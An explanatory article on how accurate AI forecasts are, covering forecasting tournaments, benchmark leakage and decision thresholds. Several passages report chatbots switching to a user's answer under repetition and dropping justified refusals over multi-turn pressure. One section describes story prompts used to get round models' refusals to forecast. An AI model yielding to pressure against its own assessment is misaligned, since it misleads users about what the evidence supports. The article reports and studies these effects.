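Experiments on other subjects suggest that chatbots are especially likely to abandon "I don't know" over the course of a conversation. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) compares medical questions that present all the possible answers at once with questions that introduce them over several turns. When the answers were spread over several turns, models were 16.4 percentage points less likely to keep a correct answer and 32.4 points less likely to maintain a justified refusal to choose.

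Users can sometimes get the answer they want from a chatbot just by repeating it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models and found that repetition worked 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than bad arguments (12.9%) or emotional appeals (13.2%). In 84% of the cases where a model switched to the user's answer, it did so right after the first push. Claude followed a less common pattern, since it gave no date after the newspaper's first push but gave one later.

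Insistence can also make chatbots less willing to answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that when the evidence was neutral, an insistent user made two of the four models more likely to decline, by 41 and 21 percentage points. The paper notes that the wording may explain this, because the user asked the model to confirm a claim and the model may have replied that it couldn't. In all three experiments on pressure, users pushed for a particular answer. The newspaper would have accepted any date, so a chatbot could give one without contradicting its assessment of the evidence.

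### What a usable answer would have looked like

Claude came closest to a useful answer with its scenarios, before the final prompt replaced them with a weekend. But it still left out the total chance of a strike and the chance of none. Polymarket's prices show the format that a planner needs:

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| US strike by 26 February | 9% |
| US strike by 27 February | 13% |
| US strike by 7 March | 42% |
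| US strike by 15 March | 50% |
| US strike by the end of 2026 | 76% |
| No US strike in 2026 | 24% |

The first two figures date from 23 February and the others from about 20 February. A forecaster would give all the figures on the same day, explain what they are based on, and define what counts as a strike (for instance, whether an Israeli attack with American refuelling aircraft would count). A shipping company deciding whether to keep a vessel out of the Gulf until 7 March could weigh a 42% risk against the cost of waiting. It could not do this with "3 March", because a chatbot can name a date without thinking a strike is likely.

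Journalists now often ask chatbots to predict the future, and finance websites regularly do so for the price of bitcoin. The resulting articles usually feature one striking number or date. Jain and bne IntelliNews covered the same crisis in the same week as the newspaper's exercise, but they reported betting odds instead. The market has a separate price for each deadline, so their articles included a spread of probabilities. A journalist could get the same from a chatbot by asking for the chance of a strike by each of several dates.

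### Asking for a story instead of a forecast

Before journalists pressed chatbots for dates, researchers had found another way around a refusal. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, questioned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, when its training data ended in September 2021, about events in 2022. They asked some questions directly. For others they requested a story set in the future, such as a scene in which a family watches the Oscars on television and the presenter announces the winner. They repeated each prompt 100 times. GPT-4, the stronger of the two versions they tested, named the actual winner this often:

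| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Part of the improvement came from GPT-4 no longer refusing to choose. When asked directly about Best Actor, it named a single person in about a quarter of its answers. It chose Will Smith, the winner, 19 times and Denzel Washington 7 times. Smith therefore accounted for 73% of the answers in which it chose someone, much closer to the 97% in the stories.

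Asking for stories also led the weaker version, GPT-3.5, to settle on a wrong answer. It gave Best Supporting Actor to J. K. Simmons in 83 of 100 stories, but Troy Kotsur won. A hundred stories about one ceremony test a model on only one outcome. GPT-4 chose Kotsur every time, which shows that it was consistent, much as Grok was about 28 February, but not that Kotsur had a 100% chance of winning.

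Both versions declined to forecast inflation directly. A story about an unnamed economist lecturing to students produced mostly wrong figures, while one about a speech by Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, produced more accurate ones. Even with the Powell story, GPT-4's figures for October 2021, the first month after its training data ended, ranged from 2.5% to 6.25% after the most extreme answers were excluded. A reader who saw only one of those speeches would have seen a precise number without knowing how much the answers varied.

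Later work has not confirmed that storytelling improves forecasts in general. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many wordings of forecasting prompts and found a negligible effect overall, though two of the prompts made accuracy worse in every model. Lu tested stories on 12 newer models with hundreds of questions from Metaculus, giving each model the same news articles whether or not it was asked for a story. For the stories, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters discuss the event. Lu had to specify that the forecasters were never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the two men regretted a failed prediction.

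Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3, the best model on direct questions, worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. The exception, a large model from Alibaba, improved only slightly. When two versions of Claude wrote scripts, their probabilities were far too cautious, at about 50% for events that happened 80% of the time.

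## Forecasting tournaments: how accurate AI forecasts were by late 2026

Grok's correct date was a single forecast, but a tournament scores hundreds. Two tournaments, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, compare AI systems with skilled people. By late 2026, the best AI systems in both were about as accurate as top human forecasters. However, those systems are built specifically for forecasting, and most of the questions have yes-or-no answers that become known within months.

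### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Every two weeks the institute gives the models 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers aren't yet available to any model. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated statistics and records. One from September 2025 was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

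ForecastBench's human standard comes from 39 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They answered its questions once, in July 2024. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that the best models of that year were about as accurate as members of the public and significantly less accurate than the superforecasters. By October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the leading model, GPT-4.5, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). They extrapolated the trend and expected the best models to match the superforecasters around November 2026.

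It happened sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. For each system, the institute calculated a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually rule out a tie only when the p-value is below 0.05, but a high p-value doesn't prove a tie, since it can also mean that there are too few questions to reveal a difference.

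Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. The institute considers these questions the better test of judgement, because a computer has an obvious advantage at looking up data series.

The people and the machines answered different questions, up to two years apart, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On a market question it subtracts the squared error of the market price $m$ from that of the forecast $p$:

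$$\text{adjusted score} = (p-y)^2 - (m-y)^2$$

A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market, whether the question was easy or hard. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market had 0.100, a difference of −0.017. The difference for Cassi's system was −0.022 on its own, much larger set. The institute acknowledges that such comparisons become less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

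### Good Judgment's objections and the replies

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected eight days after the announcement. Superforecasters normally discuss a question in teams and revise their answers as news arrives, but in 2024, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, they worked largely alone and updated their answers very little. The company also complained that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really dataset questions.

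Some superforecasters doubted the benchmark before the systems caught up. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the 2024 score by 2028, earlier than experts or the public did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many superforecasters didn't think beating that score would mean much. One expected that, with enough AI entries, one of the entries would eventually pass by luck.

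The most serious charge was copying. Tournament entrants receive the market price along with the question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts in 2025 had followed it with a correlation of 0.994. An outside analyst put a number on this. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by handing back the price from the prompt. The scale is the Brier Index,

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

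on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and a constant 50% gets 50. (ForecastBench applies it to scores adjusted for difficulty.) Copying would have earned 70.9, against 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. So copying that price can't explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters had seen the price too, and some of them mentioned it in their reasoning.

Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price they had been given. None demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters each pass the test without that correction, which Dominus defends on the ground that other people had singled them out beforehand. The institute's own simple models, which have no access to news, score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. The lower score is barely better than they would get by saying 50%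 every time. An AI forecasting events at the importer's port would have no such price to use, because nobody runs a betting market on it.

Dominus thinks the institute had disclosed all of this and the problem is other people repeating the claim. That seems right about the copying charge, but the objection about teamwork still holds, because we can't learn from the 2024 forecasts how well the same people would do working together today.

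### FutureEval: ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a leaderboard of models on a fixed prompt, tournaments for developers' own bots, and human baselines. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the professionals did not answer and made a team of the best ten, so luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen. On yes-or-no questions, the bot team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the professional team's forecast is calculated the same way.

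The head-to-head score for such a question is 100 times the logarithm of a ratio:

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 50%, the bots score about +18.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
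| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points, the lead they would get by forecasting 50.1% where the bots forecast 50%. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The p-value also implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could have a modest but real lead.

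Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot, down from nine in the spring. The typical bot is also much weaker than the best. When Wilson combined all 274 summer entries into one team, it scored −12.08, worse than the top ten in the first tournament two years earlier.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. One from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on 20 August. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew an earlier verdict that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but considers these placings closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. (De Neufville works with Preseen.)

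### Where accuracy falls

An average over hundreds of questions can hide large differences between subjects. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* compares four models from 2025 on 150 questions, 25 in each of six subjects. Without news, the models answered 84% to 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but only 40% to 56% of the financial ones. This gap is much larger than the ten-point difference that could easily occur by chance with so few questions per subject.

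Adding news articles raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68% but lowered it on entertainment from 64% to 44%. The added material sometimes misled the models. One model, asked whether applications for MATS would open in March, correctly took MATS to be an academic programme, but changed its answer after reading search results about the Mid-America Trucking Show. Another switched from "no" to "yes" on whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June after reading headlines about a likely rise to 150%.

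The wording of the request matters as well, and one of the paper's own scores illustrates this. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitical questions right, yet its Brier score was 0.40. That is impossible if its probabilities matched its answers. A forecast on the correct side of 50% has a squared error of at most 0.25, and a wrong one at most 1, so the worst possible score is

$$\frac{22 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 1}{25} = 0.34$$

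The prompt asked for "YES" or "NO" and then a confidence between 0 and 1. The likely explanation is that the model wrote "NO, 0.85" to mean 85% sure of no, while the scoring formula treated it as an 85% chance of yes. A manager who reads such an answer in a report could make the same mistake.

Models can also react too weakly to news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave small models a news item and compared how their forecasts changed with how the Metaculus crowd's forecasts changed. The models' forecasts often moved in the right direction but not far enough.

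AI models are weaker at conditional forecasts, which matter to planners because they mostly want to know what will happen if they or somebody else acts. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts at the institute think AI has improved since but is still behind the best superforecasters, and they expect better measurements within months.

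Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the planner's question. Suppose the importer asks how likely a strike is to last more than a month if the government sends a mediator. Governments tend to send mediators into stubborn disputes, so the correct probability may be higher than for strikes in general, even if mediators shorten every strike they work on. The importer wants to know what difference the mediator makes, but nobody can observe the same strike both with and without one. The institute is therefore testing models on *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on.

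Forecasts about AI itself have also done badly. Alexander writes that top forecasters, human and artificial, have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of prize problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November a mathematician at Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude. Well-calibrated forecasters would occasionally miss like this, but they wouldn't keep missing in the same direction. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to deny that anything unusual needs explaining.

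### SocietyBench: probabilities and dates on disguised events

ForecastBench and FutureEval provide little evidence of how well models predict dates of the kind that The Jerusalem Post requested. SocietyBench, the test on disguised events that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, scores dates separately. Besides the Trump tariffs and Super Micro's delisting crisis, it covers a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, and the American ruling on TikTok. For each event, the researchers chose 25 moments, showed six models everything up to each one and asked what came next. This produced about 25,000 probability questions and 2,800 scored dates in each of two languages.

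To stop the models from remembering an event, the researchers replaced every name and shifted all its dates by the same random number of days, up to 180 in either direction. Three other models then tried to identify the event, and the researchers improved the disguise if one of them came close. Restoring the real names and dates raised the probability scores by only one point out of 100, so remembering the events seems to have helped little with the probabilities.

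The probability score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between forecast and outcome. It is easy to read but, unlike the Brier score, it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a gap of 42 points by reporting 70% but only 30 points by reporting 100%. The researchers rescored the answers with the Brier score, and the models' ranking did not change.

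GPT-5.5 came first with 75.3. Claude Opus 4.8 scored much lower because it gave an average probability of only about 46% to things that happened, compared with about 74% for GPT-5.5. This would have left a planner unprepared for many real developments. Claude was better at dismissing false alarms, giving an average of 16% to things that didn't happen, compared with 22% for GPT-5.5. The models as a group had the most trouble with questions about whether something would happen within a set period, ranging from 7 to 90 days. They tended to predict that whatever was in the news would continue in the near term.

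To score dates, the researchers divided the 90 days after each cutoff into three 30-day periods. They drew a band around the true date, extending it on each side by the model's error, and trimmed it at the ends of the period. The score is the percentage of the 30 days outside the band. If the event came on day 12 and the model answered day 15, the band runs from day 9 to day 15 and covers a fifth of the period, so the score is 80.

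Wang and colleagues compare the models with a guesser who always picks the middle of the period, and they put that guesser's score at roughly 50. Under their formula, however, 50 is the lowest score this guesser can get, and the average is about 62 if events fall evenly over the period. For example, if the event comes on day 5, a guess of day 15 is ten days off, but the trimmed band covers only days 0 to 15, so the guess scores 50.

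| Model | Average date score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 62.6 |
| Middle of the period every time | about 62 |

Guessing the middle of the 30-day period requires knowing which period it is, and the models may not have known. Even so, three of the six models scored hardly better than that guess. GPT-5.5 scored about 84 to 85 on the TikTok, Super Micro and tariff events, perhaps because courts, stock exchanges and governments announce their deadlines. On the conflict between the United States and Iran, the six models scored between 58.5 and 65.6, about the same as guessing the middle of the period would score.

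### How later information leaks into tests on past events

Tests on past events are popular because they give results at once. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it ranks a new system, and a question about Mars in 2030 will take years to resolve. But a test on the past is fair only if nothing from after the forecast date reaches the model, and it takes little leakage to change a result. Suppose a model's true Brier score is 0.101 and leaked information reveals the answer to one question in five. Those questions then score 0, and the average falls to

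$$0.8 \times 0.101 \approx 0.081$$

which is the whole gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

If a model's knowledge cutoff is later than the forecast date, it may have learned the outcome in training. Search is harder to control. A page with an old address may contain new text or a sidebar of current headlines, and a search engine may rank an old article highly because of what happened later. Question writers can also leak information if they start from articles that report the outcome, because they then ask only about things that became news.

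FABench, the October 2026 test by Wang and colleagues that asked about the Bank of Korea and *Moana*, is a serious attempt to close these gaps. Its 287 questions date from 1 July 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. Half of each search's results come from an archive of pages captured before that day. The other half come from the live web, and a separate model, which is given neither the question nor the answer, withholds any page that contains later information or that it can't date. In the runs that used only the web, it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful second review of some 3,000 pages found 14 that should have been withheld but weren't. If that rate held for the rest, about 1,400 such pages reached the models, though many would have been irrelevant to the answer. The team also acknowledges that the outcomes were visible when some questions were written.

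Under these conditions, the five leading models scored 57 to 58 on the Brier Index. These scores aren't comparable with the 76.6 that Cassi's system scored on ForecastBench market questions, because the questions differ in difficulty. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already consider the outcome nearly certain. On the 54 FABench questions that had a Polymarket price, the best agents matched the market without seeing the price, which is a stronger result than the low average suggests. But on about a quarter of all the FABench questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%.

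### From a question to a probability, and back to the chatbot

Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions. For the dockworkers, these might include how often the union has struck after a contract lapsed, how far apart the two sides are on pay, and whether the government can delay a walkout. The system writes search queries for each, retrieves recent material and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make their own forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

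Combining forecasts helps because the average forecast can never score worse than the average of the separate scores. Suppose three models give the strike 40%, 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.187, while their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The average forecast can easily score worse than the best model, though, which is why adding hundreds of weak bots to the ten best doesn't help.

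Web search seems to improve forecasts more than elaborate procedures do. In FABench, it improved the forecasts of all eight models, and those that read more pages gained more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but when given search it read less than one page per question and gained little. SocietyBench tested three frameworks, without web search, that make a model plan, debate or simulate a crowd. All three made the model's forecasts slightly worse.

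A person who types a question into a chatbot usually gets one model's answer from one attempt, perhaps without any search. Metaculus enters bots that work more like this, running well-known models on one plain prompt with a summary of the news. One of them won the tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026 none reached the top ten and only one reached the top twenty. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* similarly found, for the previous season, that the software around the models matters more once everybody uses frontier models. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems, so this gap may not last.

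In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a plain-prompt bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group. Even this bot received more information than most chatbot users provide. Its prompt includes the date, the exact resolution rules, a news summary, and instructions to describe how each outcome could come about and to give extra weight to the status quo. An importer who asks "When will the dockworkers strike?" supplies none of this and words the question as if a strike were certain.

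## Forecasts used for decisions by investors, companies and public bodies

Even with a well-researched probability of a strike, the importer still has to decide whether the risk justifies paying for protection. Meteorologists have a rule for this, which Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain to users of European weather forecasts. If protection costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, and the event has probability $p$, then doing nothing costs $pL$ on average. Protection is worth buying when $pL$ is greater than $C$, or

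$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

### The price of a badly calibrated forecast

Suppose the importer can pay €20,000 per shipment for a backup route, which prevents a loss of €200,000 if the port delays the ship. The backup route is worth buying when the chance of a delay is above 10%. A model puts that chance at 15% for each of 100 shipments, so the importer buys the backup route every time and spends €2 million. But the port delays only five ships. Without backup routes, the importer would have lost €1 million, so following the forecast doubled its costs. If the 15% had been accurate, 15 delays would have cost €3 million without backup routes, so buying them would have saved €1 million.

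Errors of this size are realistic. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, none of which had search tools. On average, the models' probabilities for "yes" were 7 to 14 percentage points too high.

The same error may cost another user nothing. A company that can buy protection for €5,000 has a threshold of 2.5% and should buy it whether the true risk is 5% or 15%. If protection costs €40,000, the threshold is 20% and the company should not buy it at either risk. Only users with thresholds between 5% and 15% lose money because of the error.

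Averaging over all possible users leads back to the Brier score, a connection that Palmer and Richardson credit to the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Suppose that users' thresholds $t$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each has a loss of 1 at stake. A user acts, at a cost of $t$, if the forecast $p$ is above the threshold, and otherwise bears the loss if the event happens ($y = 1$). Compared with a perfect forecast, the average extra expense is

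$$\int_0^p t\,dt + (1-p)\,y - \frac{y}{2} = \frac{(p-y)^2}{2}$$

which is half the squared error. A better Brier score therefore saves money for users as a group, but a particular user may see none of it.

Forecasts without probabilities help fewer people. Palmer and Richardson compared a single best-guess forecast of rain over Europe with a set of forecasts that together gave a probability. For users who would act on a very low chance of rain, or only on a very high one, the single forecast was less useful than knowing how often it usually rains. A chatbot that answers "March" without giving a probability leaves an importer in a similar position.

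The rule assumes that a wasted precaution costs no more than its price. According to *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*, acting in vain can have serious consequences of its own, which planners must include. If each wasted precaution costs an extra $D$, the threshold rises to

$$\frac{C + D}{L + D}$$

An extra €20,000 for disposing of surplus parts would raise the importer's threshold for acting from 10% to 18%, so a 15% forecast would no longer justify it.

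A forecast that pays off on average can still look like a bad investment for years. MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021), in *Playing the long game*, simulated aid agencies that act on one seasonal forecast a year, and found that more than a decade could pass before an agency could be reasonably sure of being better off than if it had not acted. Similarly, if the risk of a strike is correctly forecast at 15% a year, an importer that pays for precautions every year has about a 20% chance ($0.85^{10}$) of paying for ten years in which no strike happens.

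### Samaya's earnings forecasts

In October 2026 Samaya, a start-up whose clients include banks and hedge funds, told *Fortune* that it could predict company earnings better than Wall Street analysts. The magazine asked for proof, and the two sides picked 50 companies that would report their results between 26 October and 5 November (Roberts, 2026, *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*). At least a day before each report, Samaya submitted an estimate of the company's revenue or earnings per share. Roberts compared each estimate with Bloomberg's consensus, the average of analysts' estimates.

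Samaya's forecasts were closer than analysts' to the actual results for 40 of the 50 companies. It predicted revenue of $2.30 billion for Palantir, which reported $2.31 billion, while analysts had expected $2.18 billion. Its most notable miss was the restaurant group Yum Brands, which reported earnings of $1.56 per share. Samaya had predicted $1.42 and analysts $1.49.

If Samaya and the analysts had been equally good and the 50 results independent, Samaya would have won 40 or more about once in 84,000 tries. But the results were probably not independent, because one surprisingly strong quarter can make analysts too pessimistic about many companies at once. Companies also tend to report earnings slightly above the consensus, so a crude rule that adds a little to every consensus estimate might beat the consensus more than half the time. Roberts compared Samaya only with the consensus, and describes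 the test as a small sample from a single season.

In each of its 40 wins, Samaya's estimate was closer to the result than the consensus was, so the result must have fallen on Samaya's side of the consensus. Samaya therefore correctly predicted whether a company would beat or miss expectations at least 40 times, which investors could use because share prices often react to beats and misses. But the estimates came without probabilities, and Roberts didn't record any trades, so investors can't work out from the test how much to bet or what they would have earned.

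Some sellers of AI forecasts claim very large returns. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander recounts meeting one founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another who claimed to beat the stock market by 25%. The first founder didn't expect to repeat his result, because his AI had already taken the easiest profits. Alexander believes both founders, but his only evidence is their word, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

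### FutureSearch and the common cold

FutureSearch, the company with the stock-market claim, let Alexander try its system on a question of his own. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, so he asked how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. The system put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Its reasons included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the low demand for regular nasal sprays against a mild illness. The forecast came with the caveat that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real halving might be hard to prove.

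A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on the reading of an ambiguous phrase. This agreement is reassuring but can't show that any of them is right, and nobody can check before 2040. The difference between 7% and 8.8% would matter to few donors anyway. If success were worth 20 times the cost, the threshold would be 5% and both answers would favour giving. (A donor would also need to know how much the project itself raises the chance, which Alexander didn't ask.)

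Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause on which his own movement is spending heavily. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He disregarded both figures because he thought the question was too different from those on which such systems have done well, and admitted that this looked bad in an essay predicting that other people will trust AI forecasts too little. His reason is fair, since superforecasters have also done badly on AI, but a forecast is of no use to someone who would make the same decision whatever the forecast was.

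### Forecasts of conflict and displacement

Aid agencies already act on computer forecasts, though the best-documented systems are statistical models trained on past crises rather than language models. Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)* describes a test of one such model by the Danish Refugee Council in Akobo County, South Sudan. The model combined past conflict data with warning signs identified by local peace committees. In May 2024, after violent incidents and the recruitment of children into armed groups had increased, its output reached the council's agreed threshold for action. The council organised talks between communities, and violence fell. According to the project's account, this saved up to €6.60 for every euro spent. If protection always worked that well, acting would pay whenever the chance of displacement exceeded about 15%.

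The UN's World Food Programme now uses three-month displacement forecasts to plan its programmes. It reports that the average response time fell from 80 days to 40 in a Danish Refugee Council pilot in Burkina Faso. Both results come from organisations that run or use the forecasts, without an independent referee like the one *Fortune* provided for Samaya.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. On 1 April 2026 the UN's International Organization for Migration (IOM) predicted that drought, floods and fighting would displace 304,362 people in Somalia over the next three months. According to The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026), one of IOM's data scientists thought on 20 April that the figure might be only a few percent off. But *Somalia Refugees and Internally Displaced People* (2026), from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), charts about 217,000 new displacements for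 those months, which would make the forecast 40% too high. UNHCR uses a different monitoring network, so the forecast may have been closer than that. Forecasters need to state in advance whose count will be used to check such a forecast, and a range would be more honest than an exact figure. IOM's *Drought displaces nearly 62,000 in Somalia as climate shocks intensify* (2026) rounded its projection for drought alone to "nearly 125,000".

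The start of a new conflict is harder to predict than the course of an existing one. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted monthly forecasts of armed conflict, up to three years ahead, that the Peace Research Institute Oslo helps to produce. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN programme, told The Economist that his team finds three public models useful once fighting is under way, but he considers all models unreliable about new conflicts.

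### What a language model adds to ordinary statistics

Language models don't automatically improve on such systems. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether conflict deaths in 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level within 30 days. Nemkova compared them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which received recent death counts and trends but not the name of the country. On F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching real escalations and penalises false alarms, the regression scored 0.40, Llama 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33.

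Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least news coverage per conflict event, although only 53 escalated. An aid agency following these forecasts would act in every case, which it could do without a model. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries and missed all five escalations that occurred. Both models are now old, and the test was difficult because they received only the country's name and the dates. But adding three months of conflict-event counts lowered their overall scores to 0.25 and 0.17.

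Combining a forecast with a less accurate one can still improve it if the two have different errors. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji tested this in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), using 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of their four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but combining the two improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%.

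In its simplest form, the method moves the existing forecast $g$ part of the way towards the language model's forecast $f$:

$$h = g + \lambda\,(f - g)$$

The best weight $\lambda$ depends on how the disagreement $f - g$ relates to the existing forecast's error $g - y$:

$$\lambda = -\frac{E[(f-g)(g-y)]}{E[(f-g)^2]}$$

The weight is positive if the language model's probabilities tend to be higher than the existing forecast when that forecast is too low, and lower when it is too high. If the differences between the two are unrelated to the existing forecast's errors, the weight is zero and including the language model does not improve the forecast. Tiwari and colleagues estimated separate weights for each source of forecasts, using only questions that had already resolved.

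On 520 of the questions, the existing forecast came from standard statistical methods that extend a data series into the future. The combination improved the average Brier score from 0.1737 to 0.1691, but the gains were uneven:

| Source of the questions | Number | Statistics alone | With language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 |
| Armed conflict | 72 | 0.1549 | 0.1491 |
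| Wikipedia | 61 | 0.1409 | 0.1365 |
| Weather | 78 | 0.1501 | 0.1500 |
| Financial markets | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 |

The economic questions account for about 70% of the total gain. A language model may have information about a policy change that hasn't yet affected the data, but it probably adds little to a forecast of a weather series.

By Murphy's result, a Brier score improvement of 0.00465 is worth about €465 per decision when €200,000 is at stake, averaged over all decision thresholds. Most individual decisions wouldn't change, because such small shifts in probability rarely cross a threshold. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test decisions, and they caution that a better Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions. They used open models without search and asked about past events. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar, but the margin of error included zero.

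The language models contributed most where few people had made forecasts. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If the port's base rate of strikes is 30% and a language model gives 60%, a weight of 0.20 would raise the forecast to 36%, while a weight of 0.03 would raise it only to 31%. Samaya's chief executive described a similar pattern, telling Roberts that the analysts typically won on very big companies, which attract a lot of private research. The pattern is encouraging for an importer whose port has no betting market, but it doesn't prove that small crowds cause the difference.

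The language models added about half as much value when they were given the existing forecast before making their own. The importer should therefore ask the model for a probability before showing it any other forecast.

### Systems that outsiders can't check

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, is uneasy about relying on forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. Anticipation Hub's *Demystifying artificial intelligence for anticipatory action* reports that complex agreements with technology providers can make it harder for aid organisations to manage their own data. An essay in The Economist (2026) argues that people can't contest decisions about them that rest on opaque pattern-matching.

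Users can judge a forecaster of quarterly earnings by its record without understanding how it works, as they do with human experts. They can't judge a forecast this way when the question resolves in 2040. A record also doesn't help a person whom a bank refuses a loan, because nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid it. People affected by such decisions need reasons they can dispute. A simple regression can provide these more easily than a language model, whose written explanation may not match how it produced the forecast.

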